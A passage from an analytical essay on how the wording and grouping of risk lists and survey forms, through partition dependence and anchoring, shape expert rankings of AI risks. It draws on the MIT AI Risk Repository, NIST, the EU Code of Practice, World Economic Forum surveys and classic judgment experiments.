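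| Will a described applicant get one of ten jobs, with 100 applicants? | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five differences were in the predicted direction, but most were small. Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference for the IBM question. For the lacrosse question, they found a difference when they compared the ranks of the answers but not when they compared the averages. Four of the five effects were clearly smaller than in 2003, and the one for the job applicant was about the same size.

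The values of w come from dividing the gap between the average answers by the gap between the equal shares, and are not from their paper. They are probably too low, because not everyone divided the possibilities as the wording suggested. On the Sunday question, 34% of those who got the two-possibility wording still answered close to one seventh. Even so, the 0.4 in the worked example looks high, and w seems to vary a great deal between questions.

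The remaining study tested decisions by offering participants a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if a particular share rose more than the other 29. In 2003, 23% took the gamble under the two-possibility wording and 11% under the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. This may be because the original researchers paid some participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman did not.

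Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies supported the original finding. One of those three studies used the Sunday, lacrosse and IBM questions, and they disclose that they decided only after seeing the data that support on two of the three questions would be enough. Had they counted that study as a failure, the overall result would have been "mixed" under their own rule.

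The pull of equal shares also cannot fully explain the car experiment. Students with the full diagram gave mischief 5.1%. The formula gives each of the seven options at least w/7, so w was at most 0.36. With w at that limit, the formula predicts that students with the shortened diagram would give other problems about 35%, but they gave it 14%. Forgetting or ambiguity must account for most of the shortfall. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* makes the converse point that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the researchers want cannot fully explain partition dependence.

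A list should pull experts' estimates toward an equal split most strongly for new and speculative risks, because experts who know little about a risk have little else to go on. The pull should also be strong when the list has few options, since an equal share is then far above the probability of any rare event. *To Buy or How Much to Buy?* reports that people thought a business school more likely to come first in a ranking when it was one of two options than when it was one of six. The same researchers found that the bias shrinks with knowledge but persists among leading specialists in decision analysis.

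### Splitting the criteria

In many ranking exercises, including the Carnegie Mellon method, people give importance weights to attributes such as deaths and injuries. In 1988 Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found that people give an attribute more total weight when it is split into several detailed attributes than when it is presented as one.

The formula for equal shares gives a similar result for weights. An attribute with k of the n entries starts with a share of k/n. Suppose a list has three entries, harm to health, financial loss and environmental damage, and a participant thinks harm to health deserves half the weight. If w is again 0.4, harm to health gets 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 50%, or 43%. If the organisers split it into deaths, injuries and illness, it has three of the five entries and gets 0.4 × 3/5 + 0.6 × 50%, or 54%.

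Researchers have since disagreed more about the cause than about the effect. In 2007, Jacobi and Hobbs gave an explanation close to the formula, in which people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen thought that people often use the numbers only to show which attributes matter more, not by how much. Someone who gives 100, 90 and 80 to the three most important attributes will give a divided attribute two large numbers instead of one. If Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen are right, the effect should be weaker when people think carefully about what the ratios between their weights mean.

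Xing, Williams and colleagues, in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, note that people also often spread resources over categories, even arbitrary ones. Ding and Feldman describe research in which people chose among job applicants sorted by gender, nationality or university. Both the participants and experienced recruiters picked a group that was more varied on whichever criterion had been used for sorting. If an organiser lists 24 AI risks under a handful of headings and asks experts for the top three, they might pick one risk from each of three headings, and a different set if the list had no headings. This is a guess, and the evidence on grouping is mixed. Two teams repeated an experiment with sweets in bowls, and only one found that grouping the sweets differently had an effect.

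### Numbers seen beforehand

Anchoring can occur whatever risks a list includes and however it divides them. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%, although everybody knew that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa.

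*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) gives three explanations for anchoring besides insufficient adjustment. The anchor may bring matching facts to mind, making nearby values seem more plausible. It may change how large other numbers feel, as a room feels warm to someone coming in from the cold. Or people may take it as a hint from the researcher, which is reasonable when they have no better information but makes little sense when the number comes from a wheel. A review of experiments on what people would pay for goods found that anchors had smaller effects when they were openly random or did not match the thing being judged.

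By that standard, the examples on a severity scale should be strong anchors, because they come from the researchers, describe harm, and are in dollars and deaths. But the MIT experts spread points over a scale instead of giving single estimates, and Holm and colleagues tested whether anchors have less effect on answers in that form.

In a preregistered experiment, researchers asked 732 Americans about the price of a four-star double room in central Rome on a Saturday in February 2023. Some participants first said whether the average price was above or below $134, and others whether it was above or below $546. Participants did not know that these were the lowest and highest real prices. Some then estimated the average price. Others drew a histogram, dividing 100% among 16 price bands from $0 to $799, and the researchers calculated the average from it. A control group drew the histogram without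 seeing either price first. Participants received more money for more accurate answers.

People who estimated the average directly gave a mean of $292 after the low anchor and $481 after the high anchor, a gap of $189. For people who drew histograms, the means were $339 and $418, a gap of about $80. Holm and colleagues had predicted a smaller gap with histograms, partly because drawing a whole distribution takes more thought and partly because a single-number anchor is less similar to a histogram than to a single-number estimate.

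The histogram may have weakened the anchor partly by pulling people towards spreading their points evenly over the 16 price bands. Someone who knew nothing about hotel prices and did this would produce an average of about $400. Both groups that drew histograms were closer to $400 than their direct-estimate counterparts, the high-anchor group from above and the low-anchor group from below. Holm and colleagues did not vary the price bands, so their results cannot show how much of the change came from this pull. Drawing a histogram brought the high-anchor group closer to the real average of $279.50 and took the low-anchor group further away.

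The anchors also affected how certain people seemed. People who saw either anchor gave narrower histograms than the control group, with an average standard deviation of $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one, compared with $151 without an anchor. Relative to the average price, only the high anchor narrowed the histograms. An analyst who treats a narrow distribution as a sign of knowledge could therefore mistake the form's influence for expertise.

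Anchoring is harder to identify on a severity scale, because the examples also define the levels. When Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe, the probability of one should have fallen, since fewer events would qualify. That would be a correct response to a new question. It would be anchoring if the points for "catastrophic" changed when its definition stayed the same and only the examples for the lower levels were different.

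Experts' own answers can also act as anchors. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) considers experts who fill in a form online or in a workbook instead of talking to an interviewer. In its model, a stated probability combines the expert's underlying belief with partition dependence and two anchors from answers to earlier questions. An expert who has just put 15 points on "catastrophic" for one AI risk may start from 15 when she turns to the next. Each new round of the MIT survey began with answers already filled in, which may have had a similar effect because leaving a number unchanged was easiest.

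The unit people answer in can affect their estimates even more than a number they have seen. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. One group estimated deaths per 100,000 people affected. Another learned how many people were affected and estimated how many died. A third estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and the last learned the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors. The researchers converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected. For diabetes, the four groups' averages were 487, 101, 52 and 5,666, and the recorded figure was 800.

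## The view that whoever writes the list sets the priorities

The effects described so far change how experts score the risks on a list. The third view concerns the earlier choice of which risks to list, what to call them and how to group them. Its defenders argue that this choice determines much of the result. Even an expert who scores every item carefully can't rank a risk first if it isn't listed separately.

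The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made this argument about politics in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He argued that whoever decides which questions politics is about has the most power, because everyone else then fights over those questions and ignores the others. By the same reasoning, a researcher who picks 24 risks in a hurry has as much influence on priorities as one who picks them to make a point.

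Critics who apply this view to AI disagree about which risks the lists favour, and some think they favour speculative harms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objections of researchers who thought a survey question about human extinction promoted the idea, and who wanted more attention for harms that already occur, such as discrimination. They were also uneasy about the organisers' funding, part of which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to people who worry about extinction. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, the same foundation paid for the MIT database, though Slattery and colleagues state that it had no role in the design, analysis or reporting.

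Other critics think the lists favour familiar harms, and the MIT researchers themselves make a similar criticism. Only 3% of the 74 frameworks they collected mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Most focus on language models and give little attention to AI agents, which act with some independence. Slattery and colleagues urge people who write new frameworks to cover a broader range of risks.

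### How the MIT researchers built their list

The MIT list is a good place to test both charges, because the researchers published each step. On 4 April 2024 they searched an academic database and several collections of preprints for English-language documents that combined a word for AI, a word such as "risk" or "harm", and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". Documents found through citations and experts brought the total to 17,288 records. Software that learned from their decisions put the titles most likely to be relevant first, and they stopped after 7,945, when the last 50 had contained nothing relevant. The first version of the software ranked one of the four papers they most wanted several thousand places down the queue, so they switched to a second version, which ranked it within the first two.

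They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. After registering their plan, they added a rule excluding documents on a single kind of risk. That rule would exclude a whole report on AI and biological weapons but could admit a general survey that gave the subject two lines.

Since then the database has grown through recommendations. People suggested 122 more documents up to December 2025, and the researchers accepted 31. Experts had also suggested 9 of the original 43. So 40 of the 74 frameworks, or 54% (calculated from the paper's counts), came from suggestions. Recommendations catch documents that a search misses, but they probably come from people who already know the project.

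One researcher then copied the categories out of each document, keeping the original wording. The team sorted them using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers sort the collected items into a published taxonomy, change its categories to make room for items that do not fit, and repeat until the categories stop changing.

The team started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers. They chose it because it was highly cited and among the most comprehensive. Its six broad areas were discrimination, information hazards such as privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harm. One researcher tried to sort 100 risks into these areas, but many did not fit because they concerned technical failures, attacks on AI systems, or competition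 and weak governance. The team added a seventh area for the safety and limitations of AI systems and several new subcategories elsewhere. The researcher then sorted another 100 risks, followed by the remaining 577.

Six of the seven areas in the finished taxonomy come from a list written for language models. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens". If they had begun with a taxonomy of accidents, or of harms to workers, they might have sorted the same risks under different headings.

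The database has more than doubled since its release, while the list of subcategories has hardly changed. This comparison is based on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) and *Repository Updates* (2024), and on the successive versions of the paper.

| Release | Frameworks | Risks collected | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 | 23 |
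| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The changes to the subcategories matter more to a survey than the growth of the database, because experts see only the subcategories. Lethal autonomous weapons were listed separately in the second draft but not in the third, and are now one example within "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". The team also split "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which had covered both how an AI system behaves and what it can do, and moved the second part into "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* notes that the update to 65 frameworks introduced a subcategory for multi-agent risks. About 5% of the frameworks, or three documents, mentioned these risks at that point.

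Each change had a sensible reason, but a different team could have had equally good reasons to decide the other way. People who fear killer robots most have lost their separate item on the list and now share one with people who fear computer viruses, while people who fear that AI will escape human control have gained an item.

Grouping matters too, if someone reports the results by area, because the areas differ in size. Suppose a specialist picks three of the 24 subcategories at random. The chance of picking at least one from a given area is 1 minus the chance that all three come from elsewhere:

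- for an area with two subcategories, such as misinformation, 1 − (22 × 21 × 20) / (24 × 23 × 22) = 24%
- for an area with six, such as socioeconomic harm or AI safety, 1 − (18 × 17 × 16) / (24 × 23 × 22) = 60%

This calculation is not in the MIT papers. It means that a headline such as "most experts chose a socioeconomic risk" could be true even if the experts had no opinion.

### What the source frameworks leave out

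A survey organiser could skip this work and adopt an existing framework. On average, the frameworks in the database cover 8 of the 24 subcategories, with a range of 1 to 20. In 2024 MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. In the 2026 paper, the most thorough one missed 17%, or 4 of the 24 subcategories. An organiser who borrowed a typical framework would give the experts no way to score two thirds of the entries on the MIT list.

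The frameworks omit some risks more often than others. In the version of the paper with 65 frameworks, more than half mentioned discrimination, privacy, disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and unreliable AI systems. In the current version, 49% mention AI pursuing its own goals, 38% environmental harm, 27% governance failure, 26% dangerous capabilities and 21% competition between developers.

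These figures give little support to the claim that speculative harms crowd out present ones, at least in the published frameworks. Discrimination and privacy are among the most common entries. AI pursuing its own goals is also common, but it has not replaced them. There is more support for the opposite claim, that present harms crowd out speculative ones, since the rarest entries, AI welfare and multi-agent risks, are also the least familiar. However, a low count may only mean that a subject is new, and 93% of the documents date from after 2020.

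The MIT list treats common and rare risks alike. It gives one line to discrimination and one to AI welfare, which only two frameworks discuss and which experts in the MIT survey later rated low. Critics of the focus on speculative harms can object that a risk discussed in two documents gets the same place as one described in dozens. Those who object to the focus on familiar harms can reply that listing the risk lets experts reject it themselves. The researchers had no neutral option, because dropping risks found in fewer than, say, 10% of frameworks would have let the people who wrote the earlier lists decide what to include.

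They also had no measure of each risk's importance. Slattery and colleagues recorded how often each risk appears but did not assess its likelihood or severity. They say that including a risk in the database is not an endorsement of its significance.

### Three other lists

Other schemes divide the same subject in very different ways, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes several. One taxonomy of harms, which extends a public database of more than 2,200 AI incidents, has 9 categories and 69 subcategories. A scheme for recording vulnerabilities in AI systems uses three dimensions (security, ethics and performance). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, sorts AI systems under five headings, including "people & planet" and "data & input". An expert who worked through the 69 subcategories of harm and one who worked through the three dimensions would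 almost seem to be discussing different topics.

The list most closely related to MIT's is in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024). Uuk also worked on the MIT database, and Slattery on this taxonomy, so the two are not independent. The taxonomy covers only systemic risks, meaning large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. The researchers found 1,781 documents, kept 86 after removing duplicates and screening, and derived 13 categories, including "control", "democracy", "security" and "warfare".

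The search terms used for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* affected which papers the team considered. The team tried two versions on a sample. The first would have accepted any paper that contained a word such as "structural" or "societal" anywhere near the subject, along with "risk" or "harm". The second required a fixed phrase, such as "existential risk", "systemic harm" or "societal impact". About 25% of the second version's results were relevant, compared with 13% of the first's, so the team used the second. This saved a great deal of reading but favoured writers who use those phrases. A sociologist who studies how automated welfare decisions affect a city, for example, may never write "systemic risk". The paper lists its categories alphabetically to avoid implying an order of importance.

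The American institute NIST takes a third approach. Its profile for generative AI, which produces text and images, lists 12 risks that the technology creates or worsens. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), puts two first: easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", a model's tendency to state invented facts. According to BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*, the April 2024 draft also covered data privacy, environmental concerns and intellectual property.

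The MIT researchers compared both lists with their own 24 subcategories and judged that the systemic-risk taxonomy covers 18 and NIST's profile covers 10. By a count from their table, the two have only six in common: unfair discrimination, disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, overreliance on AI, environmental harm and lack of transparency. Experts using NIST's profile would have no entry for AI pursuing its own goals, the concentration of power or rising inequality, while those using the systemic-risk taxonomy would have none for toxic content or fraud.

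The overlap is probably somewhat larger than six, because the MIT coders filed each risk under only one heading, even if it was broad enough to fit several. NIST's draft names information security as a risk but is not counted as covering "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". Similarly, Uuk and colleagues have a category for the violation of fundamental rights but are not counted as covering privacy.

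A fourth list has legal weight. The European Union's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by its chairs that the Future of Life Institute hosts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the duties behind the chapter include testing models to identify systemic risks, and assessing and reducing those risks.

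The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Before putting a model on the market, a company must report how it identified systemic risks, according to the law firm BCLP.

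| Harm | MIT list (24 entries) | Uuk and colleagues (13) | NIST's profile (12) | EU Code (4 named) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Shares a line with cyberattacks | "Warfare" | Own line | Own line |
| Cyberattacks | Shares a line with weapons | "Security" | "Information security" | Own line |
| AI acting against human interests | Own line | "Control" | None | "Loss of control" |
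| Discrimination | Own line | Own line | Own line | None |
| Environmental harm | Own line | Own line | Own line | None |
| AI systems that might suffer | Own line | Part of "harms to non-humans" | None | None |

The first two rows concern the most popular answer in the MIT survey, which combined cyberattacks and weapons in one line. The other three lists separate them. Saeri and colleagues can't tell how many of the specialists who chose the combined line were thinking of hackers and how many of biological weapons, and the two threats call for different defences.

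The EU's list has also narrowed over time. The AI Act's examples of systemic risk include harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination. The final version does not include it among the four, so a company has to consider it only if its own search for further risks identifies it. This search makes the Code more open than an ordinary list, but it also lets the companies that the rules are meant to restrain choose some of the risks.

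### Lists that decide which tests companies run

A risk left off a survey's list gets no score, and AI companies may likewise not test for risks missing from their own lists. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they will watch for and set the levels at which they must add safeguards. Staff then test each new model for those abilities.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. The company rated each new model in every category, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got "medium" for persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as rules on political campaigning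 and investigations of misuse. The safety report for its o3 model, published the same week, rated those three categories but not persuasion.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks. A reader who compared the two companies' safety reports could easily conclude that one company's models were more manipulative, when the difference was that only one company listed that risk.

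OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk category require the harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and sudden or irreversible. These are reasonable criteria for a company with limited staff, but two of them favour certain kinds of risk regardless of how large the risks are. Researchers can test whether a model helps with a laboratory procedure much more easily than whether it slowly changes what voters believe. Harm from changing voters' beliefs also tends to build up gradually, so it is less likely to count as sudden.

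A list of risks can narrow when researchers start testing for them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI wrote a framework that sorts the risks of advanced AI into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed five dimensions: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. The first two fit under misuse and the others under loss of control. None of the five obviously belongs to accidents or systemic risks.

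Organisations also reuse each other's lists. In August 2025 METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code. A young company that adapts the template will start from the Code's choices. The MIT list is used more widely. MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that governments use its work in risk assessments and that companies build taxonomies and controls on it. Its *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents by taxonomies that include one of AI risks. The map cannot show whether governments are neglecting a risk that has no category in that taxonomy. Someone who compares the map with the expert ranking might think that two sources agree about which risks exist, when both may have inherited the same categories.

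### The World Economic Forum's survey

Every year the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, asks people in business, government and research to rate a list of about 30 global risks. Between 900 and 1,500 people answered each of the surveys behind the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports. They scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 over the next two years and again over the next ten. The Forum revises the list between surveys, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether changes in rank come from changes in the world or in the list.

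In the 2023 report, AI had no entry of its own and was one of several examples in the definition of "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". The Forum gave it a separate entry in the 2024 report. Misinformation and disinformation already had an entry in 2023, when it ranked outside the top ten.

| Report | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years | AI, two years | AI, ten years |
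|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 5th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

Misinformation's jump in the ranking looks like a response to events. The item had the same name in both years. Respondents answered the earlier survey in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next survey, people had spent almost a year with software that writes convincing text, and several of the world's largest democracies were about to vote. Respondents score each risk separately, so the new item for AI did not automatically take points from the others. But it may have made them think of AI when they scored misinformation. The Forum also surveys a somewhat different group each year, which alone can change the ranks.

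AI's entry into the ten-year top ten shows the list's influence more clearly. Respondents in 2022 may have been just as worried about AI in the long run, but the only item they could rate for it also covered biotechnology and quantum computing. Nobody can say what rank AI would have had in 2023 as a separate item. Since the change, its ten-year rank has moved by one place in three reports.

The separate line for AI does not cover everything people fear from it. Fake videos made with AI can count as misinformation, and cyberattacks that use AI can count as cyber insecurity. A company that reads "30th over two years" as evidence that AI is a minor near-term risk misses that some of the harm from AI is counted under misinformation, which ranks second.

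### AI in Britain's risk register

Governments keep lists of this kind too and spend money according to them. The British government's National Risk Register places possible emergencies, such as floods, attacks and power failures, on a chart of likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition includes AI among the "chronic risks", slow-moving problems like antimicrobial resistance. It describes these briefly and leaves them off the chart. In July 2025 the government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* that covers AI.

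The distinction is reasonable, since planners prepare for a flood differently from how they respond to a technology that changes over decades. But it keeps AI off the chart, so AI cannot rank as the most serious risk, however serious officials think it is. The chart can still include specific events in which AI might play a part, such as a cyberattack on a hospital system.

Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 found in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The official risk assessment had concentrated on influenza. It also listed new infectious diseases, but its scenario for them assumed a far smaller outbreak than Covid-19. Defenders of the third view usually worry about risks that are missing from a list. The inquiry's finding suggests that a listed risk can also get too little attention if the people who describe it picture a mild version.

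### The list-makers' reply

People who write these lists know that they are choosing what to include. Their main reply is that somebody has to, because nobody can score 1,725 risks and an open-ended question only postpones the choice until a researcher groups the answers. Any selection leaves something out, so that complaint applies to every list.

Their second reply is that they choose in public. Slattery and colleagues invite suggestions through a form on their website, review them twice a year, log each update and publish the reasons for changing a category. In the draft profile for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, NIST asked the public whether it should sort the profile's 12 risks further, for example into technical risks, misuse by people and risks to society. Uuk and colleagues call their taxonomy a first version and say it records what academics discuss without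 judging whether each risk is plausible.

Openness helps readers who want to trace a decision, as what happened to the line for autonomous weapons shows. It helps readers of a ranking less, because they usually see the scores and not the drafts. Revising a list also doesn't change the answers experts have already given. If a fifth version of the MIT database adds a 25th subcategory, the specialists who took part in 2025 will not have assessed it, and their ranking will still circulate.

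The list-makers could also point to how little the MIT taxonomy has changed. The researchers added 31 frameworks and nearly a thousand risks to the first release and needed only one new subcategory. If they had missed large parts of the field in 2024, the new documents should have exposed the gaps. This is a good argument, but headings as broad as "governance failure" can absorb almost anything. The researchers also haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. One person sorted each risk, discussing it with the team when necessary, and about 13% of the entries were left unclassified because they lacked detail or did not meet the researchers' definition of a risk.

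The MIT team decided how the risks on its list were grouped. It put cyberattacks and biological weapons in one category, gave autonomous weapons no category of their own, and listed machines with hostile goals separately from machines with dangerous abilities, so that the two competed for an expert's three choices. The experts were still free to choose among the categories, and the one for cyberattacks and weapons got more than twice the votes that random choices would have given it. The claim that the team set the priorities is therefore too strong if it means that the team decided the order.

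## Are experts less affected by the list than other people?

The specialists in the MIT survey chose among categories that other people had drawn up. How much those categories influenced them depends partly on how firm their own views were. Someone who has spent ten years working on AI and cyberattacks may already have an opinion that no survey form will change. If so, experiments in which students estimate why cars fail to start are weak evidence about surveys of experts.

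The opposing argument is that expertise protects people from the list's influence only where they can check their judgment against events. A mechanic sees hundreds of breakdowns and learns roughly how often each cause occurs. An expert on AI systems taking control from people has no such cases to learn from, and has to turn arguments into a number in a format that somebody else chose.

In the 1978 study of car failures, mechanics did better than students but still gave most of the share belonging to the missing causes to the causes on the diagram.

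### Decision analysts and stock markets

Fox and Clemen, who set out their account of partition dependence in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, tested it on people who study such judgments professionally. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe the test in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, a group of academics and practitioners, how many members the society would have in five years. Each respondent divided 100% probability among five ranges. For half of them, the highest range was "more than 1,000". For the other half, the lowest range was "1,000 or less", and the remaining four divided up everything above it.

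Fox and Clemen gave a similar task to MBA students who had studied probability and decision trees. The students predicted where two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and the Jakarta index, would close at the end of the year. One list had a single option for 4,000 or below, and the other split that range into three options. The last digit of each student's phone number decided which index went with which list.

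| Who judged | Outcome | Median when it was one option | Median when it was several | Equal shares | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts | Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 20% / 80% | 0.25 |
| MBA students | NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 25% / 75% | 0.5 |
| MBA students | Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% / 75% | 1 |

The last column, which is not in the chapter, gives w, the weight of equal shares in people's answers, calculated as before.

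The typical student claimed no knowledge of the Jakarta index, and the median answers for it exactly matched an equal split across the listed options. The students rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7 out of 10, and the list still doubled their estimate. Knowledge greatly reduced the list's effect, but the effect was still large even with a fair amount of knowledge.

The decision analysts did better than the students, but not obviously better than the public. Their w of 0.25 is in the middle of the 0.04 to 0.47 range implied by the answers Ding and Feldman collected from ordinary Americans, although the questions were too different for a close comparison. The analysts were experts in probability, but not necessarily in the society's membership figures. A member who sees ranges from 400 to 1,000 may also reasonably guess that the society has several hundred members, because whoever wrote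 the ranges presumably had some idea of its size. The form would still have influenced the analysts' answers, even if it was sensible for them to rely on it.

Another of Fox and Clemen's experiments suggests that experts are not protected from the effect just because they already have all the possibilities in mind. Participants estimated how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would come top of a ranking of business schools. Naming the obvious rivals within one option (Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another) did not raise the estimate, but giving each rival its own line did. The participants already knew that Harvard has a business school, so the extra lines must have worked in some way other than reminding them.

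Direct experience with the things being judged reduces the list's influence. In a study by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, people watched objects in four shapes and two colours flash on a screen, then estimated how often each shape and colour had appeared. Their estimates leaned towards an equal split, a quarter for each shape and half for each colour. This bias weakened but did not disappear when people saw the objects more often and more slowly. This suggests that the same expert could be hard to sway on AI fraud, where cases occur daily, and easy to sway on AI systems that resist human control.

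Managers also show the effect when they divide up money. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo asked executive MBA students to divide a company's capital, either among its three divisions or among its six regional branches. Health care was the only division with a single branch. It received a median of 33% from managers who divided the money by division and 20% from those who divided it by branch. Equal shares would have been 33% and 17%, so what these managers knew about the company's past performance and prospects hardly affected the result. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb mention evidence that real conglomerates spread investment less evenly when their managers owned more of the company, but experts who fill in a survey on AI risk have no comparable stake in getting it right.

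*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* offers a reason why knowledge should make people less affected by a list. People who had to think of many causes of a fault found it hard, and gave the "all other problems" category a smaller share than people who had to think of only a few. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. Further experiments found that how easy or hard recall felt influenced people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the evidence they actually recalled. This is reassuring about experts whose subjects give them evidence to recall, but less so about judgments of harms that have never happened.

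Regular feedback may have a similar benefit. Basketball experts learn the results of their predictions within days. ESPN, an American sports network, collected predictions from basketball experts and from readers of a basketball blog, both for single games and for whole series. The experts' stated chance that a team would win the series differed by an average of 6.7 percentage points from the chance implied by their own game-by-game predictions, compared with 13 points for readers.

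### Doctors and the diagnoses left off the list

If expertise reduces the effect of a list, doctors ought to show it, since they are trained to consider alternatives and often find out what was wrong with the patient. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

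| Diagnosis | Three-option list | Six-option list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else, added together | 50% | 69% |

The ectopic pregnancy figures are 100% minus the other averages. For the same patient, doctors who saw the short list thought gastroenteritis about twice as likely as doctors with the same training who saw the long one.

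Neither of the two main theories fully explains these numbers. Under the formula for equal shares, gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have lost the same number of points, but they lost 15 and 4. Under support theory, they should have shrunk in the same proportion, to about 19% and 12%. Both processes may have been at work. Or doctors who saw "appendicitis", the textbook cause of pain in that spot, may have taken most of its share from gastroenteritis because the two are easy to confuse.

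In a second experiment, the researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which together covered every possibility. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164%, although the probabilities should total 100%.

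No physician forgets that patients may live for ten years, so memory can't explain the excess. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute it to physicians focusing on the outcome on the page and thinking only vaguely about the alternatives. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they probably didn't take the question as a hint that their outcome was likely. All four groups gave higher figures than the medical literature supported, even though records of what happens after heart attacks existed.

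The average estimates summed to about 100% when only two outcomes were possible. Of 149 final-stage medical students in Toronto, half judged the chance that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%.

Redelmeier and colleagues then asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with fever and a headache. One version of the case mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and the other also mentioned four more serious conditions. Twenty per cent of the students given the first version and 32% of those given the second recommended the scan, although both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

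These experiments show that changing the list can change both the estimates and the recommendations professionals make in their own field. The experiments had no group of laypeople, so they don't establish whether doctors are less affected than others.

### When AI researchers expect machines to outperform people

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on AI researchers. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They randomly varied many of the questions to see how much the wording mattered.

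The survey organisers asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance, and the last column gives the difference between the two dates. The organisers asked the same two questions in two earlier surveys.

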